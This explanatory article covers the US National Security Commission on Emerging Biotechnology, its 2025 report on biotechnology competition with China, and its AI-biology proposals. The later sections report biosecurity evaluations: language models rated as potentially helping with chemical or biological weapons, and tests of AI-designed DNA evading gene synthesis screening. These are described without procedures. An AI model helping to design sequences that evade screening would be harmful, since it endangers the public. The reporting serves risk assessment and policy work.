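# The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and its work on AI and biology

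## How Congress created the commission and who sits on it

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary, bipartisan advisory body of the United States Congress. Congress created it through the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), the annual defense law (NDAA), and asked it to work out what advances in biotechnology mean for national security and what the government should do about them. Senator Todd Young, a Republican from Indiana, chairs it. In its main report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), the commission warned that the United States had about three years to act or risk falling behind China for good. The commission says it will close on 31 December 2026.

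Most of the commission's work involves AI. The commission believes that AI, together with automation and better laboratory tools, is turning biology from a science of discovery into one of design, much as chemistry changed in the 1880s. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), a briefing by the nonpartisan research staff of Congress, lists the intersection of AI and biotechnology among the subjects the commission examined. The commission's proposals concern who gets biological data to train AI models and how the government should guard against dangerous uses of the results. Several members had worked on AI policy before turning to biology.

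### Engineered biology and the AI models behind it

Cells build themselves from instructions in DNA, a long molecule made of four chemical units that biologists write as A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell typically makes a particular protein, and proteins carry out most of the cell's functions. A cell will often make proteins from foreign genes as well as its own, and engineered biology depends on this. Drug companies have used this ability since the early 1980s to produce human insulin in bacteria. Newer tools such as CRISPR, a method of gene editing, let researchers change DNA at a chosen spot. The commission concentrated on this kind of work, the design and engineering of biological parts and systems. Its 2025 report largely left out brain-computer interfaces, which the commission returned to in September 2026.

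Gene synthesis is the manufacture of DNA from scratch to match a sequence in a computer file. A laboratory sends a company the sequence it wants and receives the physical DNA in the mail. The customer never needs a sample of the organism the sequence came from, which is very convenient for honest researchers but worrying if the organism is a dangerous virus. To address this risk, manufacturers use gene synthesis screening, which checks who is ordering and whether the sequence is dangerous.

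The two kinds of AI model that matter here are large language models and biological design tools. A large language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, learns mainly from text. It can explain a laboratory method, summarize papers or help a student find out why an experiment failed. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as DNA or protein sequences, and predicts or designs biological parts. The best-known relative of these tools is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Scientists have used it to predict hundreds of millions of structures. A novice can talk to a language model, but a design tool returns a structure or a string of letters, and its user usually needs training to know what to ask for and what to do with the answer. The two kinds overlap, since a language model can also write the code that runs a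 design tool. The commission uses the term "AIxBio" for the whole field, meaning the use of AI to predict, design or test biological molecules, cells and organisms.

### What section 1091 asks for

Section 1091 of the 2022 defense law, headed "National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology", created the commission. Its purpose clause is narrow, directing the commission to examine biotechnology as it bears on the work of the Department of Defense. The duties listed below that clause are broader, covering American competitiveness, foreign investment, education, the risks of military biotechnology, ethics, international standards for "digital biosecurity", ways to share data among government, industry and universities, and anything else the commission considers relevant to national security. The text does not name AI, which came in as one of the "associated technologies". The commission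 read its mandate broadly, and its 2025 report counts economic resilience, health, food and energy as matters of national security.

Congress gave the commission twelve members and split the appointments evenly between the parties. The chair and the senior minority member of each chamber's Armed Services Committee each named two people, one sitting member of that chamber and one outsider. The top majority and minority leaders of the House and Senate named one each. The two committee chairs then jointly picked the commission's chair, and the two senior minority members picked the vice chair.

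President Biden signed the law on 27 December 2021, so the commission came into existence 30 days later, on 26 January 2022. Appointments were due within another 45 days, but nobody met the deadline. Inside Defense, a trade publication, reported that the committee leaders announced eight members in March 2022, but that the last four, along with the chair and vice chair, were not announced until nine months later. Under the law's original text, the power to fill an empty seat lapsed after the deadline, and the commission shrank by that seat. Congress seems not to have enforced this rule, because all four late appointees took their seats.

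An interim report was due after one year and a final report after two. One year after its legal start, the commission had had a chair for only a few weeks. *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, a slide presentation by commission staff to the National Academies (Frazer, Moss and Evans, 2025), gives the commission's start as March 2023. That cannot be the legal date, but it fits the start of the commission's research in April 2023.

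NSCEB describes itself as a "legislative branch advisory entity". It can ask any federal department for information, borrow staff from the Pentagon and hire experts. Members and staff can get security clearances, and the commission added a classified annex to its unclassified final report. Section 1091 does not give it power to issue subpoenas, regulate companies or spend money on biotechnology programs. Its recommendations take effect only if Congress, the president or an agency acts on them.

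In *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021), a collection of expert comments from CNAS, a Washington security think tank, Martijn Rasser singled out the commission as the most consequential technology provision in the $770 billion law.

### The commissioners

The first chair was Jason Kelly, co-founder of Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that engineers cells for other firms. Kelly knew the industry and had a direct stake in its success. Young replaced him in September 2024. NSCEB's *About the Commissioners* lists eleven members, while the Congressional Research Service counted twelve in April 2025. Kelly's empty seat probably accounts for the difference.

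Senator Todd Young had already spent some years on technology policy. In 2023 Young and Senators Chuck Schumer, Mike Rounds and Martin Heinrich ran a series of forums to educate the Senate about AI. Their roadmap for AI legislation, published in May 2024, backed spending at least $32 billion a year on non-defense AI research and development. Young also co-sponsored a 2024 bill to give a legal basis to the government's AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models. *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, a page on Young's website, presents biotechnology as the next phase of a competition with China that will define the century. Young has also spoken about catastrophic risks, telling *The Washingtonian* in 2026 that "our job in government is to deal with tail risks," meaning events that are unlikely but disastrous.

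Michelle Rozo, the vice chair, came from the National Security Council, the White House staff that coordinates security policy. The other three members from Congress are Senator Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, Representative Stephanie Bice, an Oklahoma Republican, and Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose California district covers part of Silicon Valley. The four lawmakers are evenly split by chamber and by party. They are especially important because they can introduce the commission's proposals as bills.

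Most of the outside experts have worked in the defense establishment. Dov Zakheim was the Pentagon's comptroller, its chief financial officer. Alexander Titus was its assistant director for biotechnology, which makes him the member who has run biotechnology policy in the department that section 1091 mainly concerns. Paul Arcangeli was staff director of the House Armed Services Committee, which helps write the NDAA each year. Dawn Meyerriecks was the CIA's deputy director for science and technology. Angela Belcher, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, is the group's academic scientist, known for using engineered viruses to assemble battery materials.

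The remaining member, Eric Schmidt, is a former chief executive of Google and the commission's closest tie to the world of AI policy.

All the commissioners endorsed the 2025 report. This agreement across party lines is useful because the commission can only persuade. Its membership leans toward defense and intelligence, so it is unsurprising that the commission did not treat biotechnology mainly as a public health question.

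### The AI commission as a model

Schmidt had previously chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, another temporary body that Congress set up through a defense law, from 2018 to 2021. Its mandate was to advance AI so as to "comprehensively address the national security and defense needs of the United States", and Congress used the same phrase in section 1091. The biotechnology commission has largely the same assignment, applied to a different technology. One notable addition is that Congress asked the newer commission how to "advance and secure" its technology, while the older mandate referred to advancing AI.

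Both commissions also took classified and unclassified evidence, published an interim report, and sent Congress draft provisions before the final report was ready. The AI commission heard more than 200 briefings in roughly its first eight months. Congress put most of the commission's first batch of recommendations, from March 2020, into the defense law for fiscal year 2021.

The AI and biotechnology commissions differed in membership and legal status. The AI commission had fifteen members, none of them serving in Congress, and sat in the executive branch. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, sued it for access to its records and meetings, and in June 2020 a federal court ruled that it had to open its meetings to the public. Congress placed the biotechnology commission in the legislative branch, which the Freedom of Information Act does not cover. It is unclear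 whether the lawsuit prompted that choice, but outsiders have fewer legal means of seeing how the biotechnology commission reached its conclusions.

The larger difference is how long each commission continued after its final report. The AI commission published its report in March 2021 and dissolved seven months later, on 1 October. By December 2024 Congress and the executive branch had carried out roughly a fifth of its recommendations. Congress gave the biotechnology commission at least 18 months after its report, which the commission planned to spend helping members of Congress and their staff introduce and pass bills.

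In October 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit, through a family foundation to continue the AI commission's work and extend it to other technologies. The project published its own action plan for American leadership in biotechnology in 2023, and it arranged a joint event with the biotechnology commission for the release of the April 2025 report. The commission's members therefore include the founder of a private group that campaigns in the same field.

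### The interim report and the work of 2024

The commission dated its interim report December 2023 and released it in January 2024. The report covered biotechnology's uses in health, food, energy and the wider economy, and explained how the commission planned to develop its policy proposals. The commission's central judgment was that the United States was still ahead, despite China's considerable efforts to overtake it.

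In the letter that opens the 2025 report, Young and Rozo recall saying "a little over a year ago" that the United States was ahead, and write that they now believe it is falling behind in key areas. The two positions are closer than they sound, since a country can lead overall and trail in particular fields. In the report's first chapter, the commission still credits the United States with the global lead "for now".

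Between the two reports, the commission mostly consulted people and wrote. During its research period, which ended in February 2025, it met or interviewed more than 1,800 people from over 30 countries. NSCEB's *2024 End of Year Update* (2024) reports 19 white papers for that year, including a January series on AI and biology, and mentions a strategic report the commission requested from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

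The commission also had its first successes in Congress before it delivered its main report. The four congressional commissioners introduced bills on agricultural biotechnology, and in July NSCEB (2024) reported that an intelligence bill now included an amendment on assessing biotechnology threats. The defense law for fiscal year 2025, which passed that December, required the Pentagon to publish a yearly biotechnology roadmap and to set up a "sandbox", a secure setting where the department and companies can try out combined uses of AI and biotechnology. It also required the intelligence agencies to make a rapid assessment of Chinese biotechnology.

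### When the commission ends

Sources differ on when the commission ends. Under section 1091 as Congress passed it, the commission terminates 18 months after it submits its final report. The report came out on 8 April 2025, so the commission would end on 8 October 2026. The report gives the same 18-month rule, "as required by statute". An online encyclopedia entry, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*, repeats the rule and adds that a proposed extension failed.

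Khanna introduced the proposal in October 2024 as the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024). It would have replaced the 18-month rule with a fixed date, 31 December 2026. It would also have declared the late appointments valid and added six months to the deadline for the final report, which had already been extended from two years to three.

Even if the bill failed, its text may have become law, because Congress often moves the text of a small bill into a larger law. The commission now uses the end date that Khanna proposed. "Our statutory authority from Congress expires on December 31, 2026," NSCEB (2026) states in its September newsletter. Its web page on the commissioners repeats a paragraph from the 2025 report almost word for word, but replaces the 18-month rule with "December 2026". A change in the law after April 2025 would explain the new date, but the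 commission cites no such law, so the legal basis for its last twelve weeks remains unconfirmed. The December date is still the better one to use, because the commission probably knows when its own authority ends. In the same newsletter, its executive director, Caitlin Frazer, asked supporters to choose one new thing they would do for the cause in 2027, when the commission would no longer exist.

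## The April 2025 report: the race with China and the main recommendations

In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, NSCEB bases its warning about China on AI's potential to make biology easier to engineer. Humans have about 20,000 genes, and most of the resulting proteins do several jobs, so biologists often cannot predict what a genetic change will do. The commission expects that AI models will learn patterns from biological data that let engineers program a cell despite this, without fully understanding how it works. The country that masters this first would have better medicines, crops and weapons, and more say over how everyone else uses the technology.

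The commission says China has been preparing for about 20 years. Its government announced plans for biotechnology industrial bases in 2007 and named biotechnology a "strategic emerging industry" in 2011, which brought subsidies and other financing. It now has more than 100 biotechnology research parks. The commission expects China to acquire foreign technology by purchase or theft, produce at a scale and price that nobody can match, and then restrict supply when that is politically useful, as it has done in other industries. The report opens with a fictional scenario in which researchers in Shanghai cure cancer, a crisis breaks out over Taiwan, Beijing withholds the drug, and Americans fill the streets demanding that their government abandon the island.

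Finally, the commission predicts a "ChatGPT moment for biotechnology" and writes that if China reaches it first, the United States will never catch up. It therefore wants the government to both speed up American innovation and slow China down.

This last step is the weakest, and the report contains evidence against it. The commission writes that the United States nearly lost the ability to make leading-edge computer chips, then became a global hub for making them again after Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in 2022. China caught up in biotechnology from far behind. Countries can evidently catch up after falling behind, although it is expensive. It is also unclear how much of a lead AI alone would give. The commission says American companies struggle mostly with funding, regulation and a shortage of factories, and a better AI model would not end that shortage.

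### The evidence about China

Much of the case concerns WuXi AppTec, a Chinese firm that develops and manufactures drugs for other companies. In 2023 it had almost $6 billion in revenue, and it makes essential ingredients for medicines that treat leukemia, obesity and HIV. NSCEB compares it to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. The commission also states that WuXi AppTec has transferred American intellectual property to the Chinese government. The report makes this serious accusation in half a sentence and doesn't say what the company transferred or when.

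The commission's best-known statistic is that 79% of US biopharmaceutical companies depend on WuXi AppTec and other Chinese contractors. The April report attributes it to "an industry trade group". NSCEB's *The Future of U.S.–China Biotechnology Competition* (2025), a staff paper from December, identifies the group in its references as the Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), which published its survey in May 2024. The 79% includes any company that relies on Chinese firms for at least some component of its manufacturing, so one that buys a single ingredient counts the same as one that could not operate without its Chinese supplier. The survey therefore does not support the commission's stronger claim that the American industry is "utterly reliant" on WuXi AppTec. A more worrying figure is the eight years or more that American firms think they would need to find alternatives to WuXi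 AppTec.

The report also says China's biopharmaceutical research spending rose 400-fold over the past decade, which is the least reliable of the three figures. The main text does not state the source, the starting amount or whose spending is counted. A 400-fold rise in ten years means growth of about 82% a year, which is possible for a group of young companies that began with almost nothing but hard to believe of a whole country's drug research.

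Other numbers in the report are more informative. Companies headquartered in China launched 3% of the world's clinical trials in 2013 and 28% in 2023. In synthetic biology, the engineering of organisms with new functions, China's share of the most-cited papers rose from 13% in 2010 to 60% in 2023, while the American share fell from 45% to 7%. Citations are an imperfect measure because researchers often cite colleagues in their own country, but that habit alone is unlikely to explain such a large change.

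The commission has less evidence that China would cut off supplies. Its main example is China's decision in late 2024 to stop exporting gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, to the United States. The US Geological Survey estimated that a complete cutoff could cost the American economy $3.4 billion, or about 0.01% of its yearly output. Losing a cancer drug would be far worse for the people taking it. Americans' exposure is harder to judge, because the commission's figures for dependence on China range from "up to 90%" for common medicines such as ibuprofen to at most 28% for imported active ingredients as a whole.

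### The three-year warning

The three-year deadline is NSCEB's judgment, based on two years of research and consultation, including classified material. The commission does not explain why it chose three years rather than two or six. It claims that policymakers have until about April 2028 to act, and the loss of U.S. preeminence itself could come later. Some coverage blurred this distinction. BioCentury's *U.S. risks ceding biotech to China, commission warns* (2025), an article in a trade publication, reported that the United States would cede its preeminence within three years unless the government acted urgently.

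The commission did not say what would count as losing. If the test is highly cited papers in synthetic biology, the United States had already lost to China by 2023, but the report still puts it first in patents, companies and Nobel Prizes. Without an agreed test, it will be difficult to say in 2028 whether the warning was right.

The December 2025 staff paper has the strongest new evidence, nearly all of it about drugs. Large drug companies often license a promising drug from a smaller firm, paying for the right to develop and sell it. NSCEB staff report that Chinese companies received 5% of the licensing deals with at least $50 million upfront in 2022, and 42% in the first quarter of 2025. China also listed more than 7,100 clinical trials in 2024, compared with about 6,000 for the United States. The staff conclude that the window is "closing far faster than anticipated", but don't give a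 new date.

These numbers reflect a different problem from the one in the April report. When an American company licenses a Chinese drug, it gains rights to a Chinese invention, and American startups that hoped to sell the same buyer a similar drug lose out. China also won some of this business through better regulation. Approval to start a clinical trial there often used to take more than a year, but since 2018 a company has been able to start if the regulator raises no objection within a set period. The staff still blame theft and artificially low prices for part of China's rise. One person told them that every innovative American biotechnology firm has a Chinese "shadow" firm copying its work, but they could not verify this.

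The commission's language became stronger in 2026. In February, NSCEB's *Shaping the Future of Biotechnology* (2026) said that "the United States is losing" and that China was moving faster than expected. In June, NSCEB's *U.S. vs. China* (2026) said that the United States still had no national biotechnology strategy, while China was carrying out the kinds of policies the commission had recommended to Congress. Yet the July issue of NSCEB's *Monthly Newsletter* (2026) linked to a Reuters story about a survey in which the United States still led in biotechnology innovation. Respondents saw China as the clear leader in two of six areas, clinical development and supply chains. The survey measured opinion, but its results fit the commission's data better than the unqualified claim that the United States is losing.

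### Money, coordination and regulation

The report makes 49 recommendations, and says Congress "must" carry out 18 of them and "should" carry out the other 31. The main one is to spend at least $15 billion over five years, mostly to attract private investment. At $3 billion a year, that is about as much as the government already spends on seed grants for small technology companies across all fields. The money would also fund the proposals on biological data, research and biosecurity.

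NSCEB wants a National Biotechnology Coordination Office (NBCO) in the White House to oversee the effort. The president would appoint its director, who would write a national strategy, lead a committee of the agencies involved and report to Congress every year. The director would also hold a senior post in the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending. That post is probably the most important part of the design, because a coordinator with no influence over budgets can do little more than ask agencies to cooperate. According to the commission, earlier attempts at coordination never put a senior official in charge.

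The NBCO would also try to simplify regulation. More than 15 federal offices help regulate biotechnology, and they sometimes disagree about who is responsible. Agencies passed the developers of one kind of genetically engineered mosquito back and forth for nearly ten years, while similar mosquitoes modified without biotechnology won approval in five. Regulators have approved apples that do not turn brown, but a pear with the same trait would probably face the same long review.

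The commission proposes exempting products from review, or reviewing them faster, if they could have arisen in nature or through conventional breeding, or if they closely resemble products already on the market. Agencies would keep their legal powers, and a White House office would settle disputes between them. Companies would apply through a single website, and regulators could test new procedures in short trials. Much would depend on how regulators decide whether a product is familiar enough to skip review.

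The commission also wants more regulators. It heard that only nine people at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) worked on the safety of food from engineered plants and microbes. The Department of Agriculture's plant and animal health service received 43 requests for review in 2023, up from an earlier average of 4.5 a year. Commission staff later published 83 further options for changing the rules, according to NSCEB's *New Analysis Since April 2025*.

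### Helping companies grow

Many biotechnology companies can raise money for research but not for their first factory. A plant for testing whether a process works at larger scale can cost $100 million to $200 million, and a full commercial plant up to $2 billion. Venture capitalists will pay to develop a product and private equity firms will pay to expand a proven one, but few investors fund the stage in between.

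To help fill that gap, the commission proposes an Independence Investment Fund. The Department of Commerce would set its priorities, and professional managers outside government would choose the companies. Michelle Rozo, the commission's vice chair, told BioCentury that the fund would operate much like a venture capital firm. It would receive about $1 billion, and the commission wants roughly 30% of that, or about $300 million, reserved for biotechnology. That would pay for two or three test plants at most. The commission complains that no existing public fund is meant to create a competitor to WuXi AppTec, but the new fund could create one only if private investors supplied most of the money.

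The commission also wants the Departments of Energy and Commerce to build a network of shared test plants for industrial products, such as chemicals made by microbes. Companies would pay to use them, as they do at a similar plant in Ghent, Belgium. The government would use the fees to gauge demand and would build more plants only if companies needed them. Drug companies would get a separate $120 million center for developing new manufacturing methods.

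Government purchasing would give companies another incentive. In an advance market commitment, an agency promises to buy a product that does not exist yet if a company makes it at scale. In an offtake agreement, the agency promises repeated purchases of an existing product. A company can show either promise to investors. The government could commit to products it turns out not to need, so the commission asks for yearly reports to Congress.

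The report has no separate chapter on agriculture, but the regulatory proposals would affect it heavily. The commission's favorite example is the Rainbow papaya, which scientists engineered to resist a virus that was destroying Hawaii's crop. Regulators approved it in 1997 after an expedited review, and farmers were soon growing papayas again.

### Defense and limits on Chinese business

For the military, NSCEB asks Congress to spend at least $762 million over five years on commercial plants that would use biology to make products such as rocket propellant, jet fuel and textiles for uniforms. The Pentagon had already given 34 companies grants to plan such plants. Under the recommendations, the Pentagon would also commit to buying products and revise its product specifications, some of which only traditional manufacturing methods can meet.

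The commission wants the Pentagon to adopt ethics principles for biotechnology, as it did for AI during the first Trump administration. They would cover the use of biotechnology to improve soldiers' performance, including consent, whether the effects are reversible, and whether soldiers could pass changes on to their children. The commission rules out biological weapons but points out that the ban on them doesn't address many other military uses of biology.

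Several proposals would restrict business with China. Recommendation 2.5b would bar companies that work with the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the intelligence agencies or the Department of Health and Human Services from using certain Chinese suppliers. The ban would cover biotechnology companies on two government lists, one of Chinese military companies and one of firms subject to export restrictions, plus any others the president designated. Contractors would get time to end long-term contracts. Congress later enacted a version of the ban in the BIOSECURE Act.

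The commission also says that rules on American investment in Chinese biotechnology should "ensure" that US capital does not support dangerous work, but it would start by only requiring investors to notify the Treasury. The Treasury would report to Congress after a year, and Congress could then consider a ban. Gathering information first is sensible because about a fifth of American investment deals in China do not disclose their value. Public companies in critical technologies would also have to disclose when they depend on a single supplier in a country such as China. The interagency committee that reviews foreign investment would get wider powers over Chinese purchases in the United States.

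The commission is more cautious about export controls. Controls on chips work partly because only a few allied countries make the machines needed to produce them. In biotechnology, much of the value lies in people, data and know-how, which are hard to stop at a border. The commission therefore suggests blocking sales of only a few sophisticated items to China, and lifting the controls when they stop working.

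The remaining recommendations concern people, information and allies. Federal employees would be trained in biotechnology, workers would get nationally recognized credentials, and foreign experts, especially from allied countries, could apply for new green cards. A new Office of Global Competition Analysis would compare American technology with that of rivals. Intelligence agencies would tell Congress what they need to follow foreign biotechnology, and the military would include biotechnology in its war games. The commission also wants joint research, shared biological data and coordinated export controls with allies, and pooled purchasing among NATO members.

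### Reception and criticism

Industry and research groups mostly welcomed the report, unsurprisingly, since it offers them money and lighter regulation. EBRC (2026), a consortium of engineering biology researchers, urged the White House to adopt the report's recommendations. BIO, Eli Lilly (a drug company) and Ginkgo Bioworks (which the commission's first chair co-founded) have endorsed a bill based on one of those recommendations. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, also supported the report.

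*A Biotech Strategy Toolkit*, published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, objects that the report uses "biotech" too broadly, without separating research from regulation or drugs from agriculture, and that its discussion of China needs more analysis. The first objection is fair, because the best evidence of Chinese success concerns drugs, but several of the largest proposals would support industrial chemicals and military supplies. The December paper partly answers it by arguing that profits from drugs pay for the research and attract the talent that other parts of biotechnology rely on.

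BioCentury criticized the commission for treating any Chinese gain in biotechnology as an American loss. A cancer drug developed in China can save American lives, and the American companies that license Chinese drugs evidently expect to benefit from them. Cutting off Chinese manufacturers could also hurt the patients the commission wants to protect. If companies need eight years to replace WuXi AppTec, a fast ban could cause the shortages that the report warns about.

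The commission proposes giving companies time to switch and helping to build alternatives first. It acknowledges that small companies must sometimes choose between "doing business with China or going out of business", and argues that restrictions have to come with new support at home. At BIO's 2025 convention, Rozo said the issue was who controls the intellectual property, infrastructure and supply chains, rather than where companies make medicines, according to Bio.News' *NSCEB members tell BIO 2025 about biotech and national security*.

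None of the report's 49 recommendations is a general ban on scientific collaboration with China, although BioCentury wrote that the commission wants to sever academic ties with the country. The report does contain the line "China does not have a right to American research", but the commission favors working with China, "where prudent", on standards for biosafety and biosecurity.

The most damaging objection is that the commission overlooked a threat from the US government. BioCentury noted that the commission finished its report before the Trump administration froze billions of dollars in research funding to elite universities, cut deeply into research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and pushed out a quarter of the FDA's staff. The article dates the report's completion to 2024, which is slightly too early because the commission's research ran until February 2025, but the error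 doesn't undermine the objection. The commission had asked for more regulators and more research money, and the government was cutting both when the report came out.

NSCEB's *The Future of Science* (November 2025) warns that the United States is losing its edge in science as a whole and calls for continued support for basic research. It is another staff paper and does not necessarily represent the commission's official position. The staff blame stagnant funding and a grant system that leaves university researchers spending over 40% of their time on administration. They propose shorter applications, small grants for young scientists, and a "golden ticket" that each reviewer could use to fund an idea that other reviewers disliked.

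These reforms may well be good, but they do not address the objection. The paper never discusses the 2025 cuts, and "stagnates" understates what BioCentury described. It cites a news article on NIH reform and budget cuts, but only to show that others also want less paperwork. The commission probably had a political reason to be careful, since it needed a Republican Congress and White House to carry out its plans.

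## AI and biology: from the 2024 papers to the 2025 recommendations

The commission's staff first set out their views on AI in four short papers in January 2024. The papers were not official positions of the commission, although its expert members contributed to them. The first, NSCEB's *Introduction to AI and Biotech* (2024), began its list of risks with the danger that the United States would use AI too little in biology and fall behind its competitors. It also listed the risks that inaccurate models would lead researchers into failed experiments and that AI could help someone create a harmful biological agent.

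The commission kept these priorities in 2025. Chapter 4 of its main report covers research and safety, and only one of the chapter's nine recommendations is mainly about preventing accidents and biological attacks.

### The 2024 risk assessment

The third paper, NSCEB's *Risks of AIxBio* (2024), advised policymakers to judge risk by the type of AI tool, the user's skill at biological experiments and the user's intent. A table combines the tools with the levels of skill. Commission staff thought amateurs probably couldn't operate a biological design tool, but an amateur using a large language model might wrongly believe they knew enough to build a weapon. The staff worried most about experts with design tools, who might design pathogens that are more harmful or that evade screening or detection. Flawed training data could also lead these experts to make something dangerous by accident.

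The staff concluded that language models did not yet significantly increase the risk of a biological weapon. A model might find a dangerous mutation quickly, but only because scientists had already published it, and the user would still need extensive laboratory training to use it. Intent was harder to deal with, since harmful and harmless users can ask the same questions.

The table's finding on experts who use language models was doubtful even then. The staff listed help with brainstorming new pathogens or ways to spread them as an "advantage" but found no risk of concern, even though experts are the people best able to act on such ideas. The staff did admit that few studies had measured the real risk of any of these tools.

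### How the assessment has aged

The best test of the claim about amateurs came two years later in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which reports a randomized trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. They spent eight weeks on tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

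AI did help with some of the work. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. The researchers estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range is 0.74 to 2.6. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, which fits the 2024 view that written advice is a poor substitute for practice.

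AI companies' ratings of newer models are more worrying. Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make or obtain a weapon and use it, with potentially catastrophic results. Anthropic cannot be certain that Mythos 5.1 reaches CB-1, but treats it as if it does. On a test of virology questions that include images, the model scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.22.

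To meet CB-2, a model must be able to replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could not. Biologists gave its help a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saved an expert meaningful time. It also made large errors of scale, presented guesses as figures and rarely produced new ideas. However, Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the earlier Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. That contradicts the 2024 table, in which experts using language models were not a concern.

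The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the November successor in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He agreed that it had not reached CB-2 but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability in advance.

The trial and the ratings are compatible. The trial used models that were about a year older, and many of its participants failed at the laboratory work, where a model that does well on written tests may be of little use. The 2024 judgment is out of date for people with some training, though AI may still be of limited help to complete novices.

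The staff's concern about design tools has held up better. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) found that the tools could design simple molecules, including toxins. Some redesigned toxins might get past screening software that looks for sequences similar to known ones. The report also found that the tools could not design a new virus capable of causing a pandemic, and that anyone who tried would still have to build and test the result. AI models have since come closer to designing such a virus. In September 2025 scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that AI models had written complete genomes for working viruses that infect bacteria. These viruses are far simpler than those that infect people, and the scientists had to test many designs to find the few that worked.

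The distinction between language models and design tools has also become less clear. The staff wrote in 2024 that a chatbot anyone could use to run design tools was "still far from a reality", though one company had already built a version for its own employees. Anthropic now tests whether its language models can design DNA that gets past screening, a danger the staff had linked to design tools. Mythos 5.1 met all the test's criteria for one of ten pathogens. Anthropic doubts that a good score means the DNA would work, and plans to retire the test.

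### Why data limits AI in biology

AlphaFold shows what good data can do. Google DeepMind trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of protein structures determined by experiment. According to the National Academies, the training data included several hundred thousand structures, most of them contributed by individual laboratories over decades. NSCEB staff wrote in 2024 that only about 100,000 unique proteins had known structures, compared with billions of known protein sequences. After training on known structures, AlphaFold could predict the structures of proteins for which only the sequence was known.

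This worked because the archive paired each sequence with the protein's shape, which the model had to predict. Most biological data has no such pairing. Scientists have shared more than 15 million genome sequences of the virus that causes COVID-19, but only a small fraction come with measurements of how the virus behaves, such as whether it escapes the antibodies that vaccines produce. A model trained on the sequences alone learns which variants exist but little about how their differences affect the virus's behavior.

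NSCEB's June 2024 staff paper *Driving AIxBio Innovation Through Data* concluded that a shortage of usable data was holding back AI in biology, and that the next models would need datasets of unprecedented size. The commission built the first part of chapter 4 of its 2025 report on this idea.

### The data proposals

Government, university and company laboratories store biological data differently. NSCEB writes that a researcher may spend months finding, cleaning and combining datasets to answer a single question. Even the large genetic databases at the National Institutes of Health are split up in ways that make them hard to use together for training AI.

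The commission recommends creating the Web of Biological Data, a single point of access that the Department of Energy would run. In the first two years, the department would choose a National Laboratory to manage it, and the laboratory would work out how to connect existing datasets. The laboratory would then begin linking all biological data from federally funded sources, and could add other sources later. Researchers would also get computing tools for analyzing the data.

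The commission also wants a standard for AI-ready data so that datasets on the shared website can be combined. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, would spend two years defining the standard and checking that it didn't overburden researchers. At a minimum, the data would have to be in raw form and include the experiment's controls and descriptions that software can read. Other researchers would have to be able to retrieve it with software within a year of collection. Over the next three years, NIST would put the standard into effect for large federally funded datasets, with exemptions case by case.

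The commission would write this requirement into the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the rules for government purchasing. That would leave out a lot of research, because universities receive most of their federal money as grants, which follow other rules. Agencies would also have to change their grant terms, and the commission leaves NIST to coordinate that with them.

Two other proposals would produce new data. The Department of the Interior would sequence the DNA of animals, plants, fungi and microbes in five national parks, then in 20 more, and eventually on other federal land. The National Science Foundation would coordinate a network of "cloud labs", where scientists control automated equipment remotely, and would fund at least five new ones. The machines could run many experiments the same way, which would make the resulting data ideal for training AI.

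Cloud labs could also do some of the manual work that the novices failed at in the trial by Hong and colleagues. The commission's description of the network does not mention checks on customers or their experiments. The commission knew of the problem, since the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024) records that its representative spoke at a workshop where the organizers invited participants to consider misuse.

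The largest research proposal is a challenge to make biology "predictably engineerable", so that a designed cell works as intended as reliably as a circuit does. The commission asks for at least $5 billion for it over five years, a third of the $15 billion it wants in total. One agency would lead, and the funders would split the goal into smaller problems and hold back some of the money until someone solved them. Paying for results protects taxpayers only if the funders can define success, which may be the hardest part for a goal this broad. A companion challenge would tackle manufacturing at larger scale, and six new biotechnology centers in the National Laboratories would support both.

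### Open data and biosecurity

The commission wants American researchers to share data widely while keeping sensitive data from China. It recommends that Congress hold hearings on how well the government enforces two measures from 2024, an executive order on bulk personal data and a law on data brokers, and add powers if those measures prove too weak. It does not propose a new ban aimed at China. The commission defines sensitive biological data as data that could identify a person or group. This category can grow, as it did when scientists discovered that data on gut microbes, once considered harmless, can identify the person the microbes came from.

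This protects privacy, but better data could also make it easier to design a weapon. The National Academies committee found that AI could not design a pandemic virus, partly because so little data links a virus's genes to traits such as how easily it spreads. The shortage is therefore a safeguard, though it also slows medical research. If the government collected such data, standardized it and posted it in one place, a future model could be trained on it.

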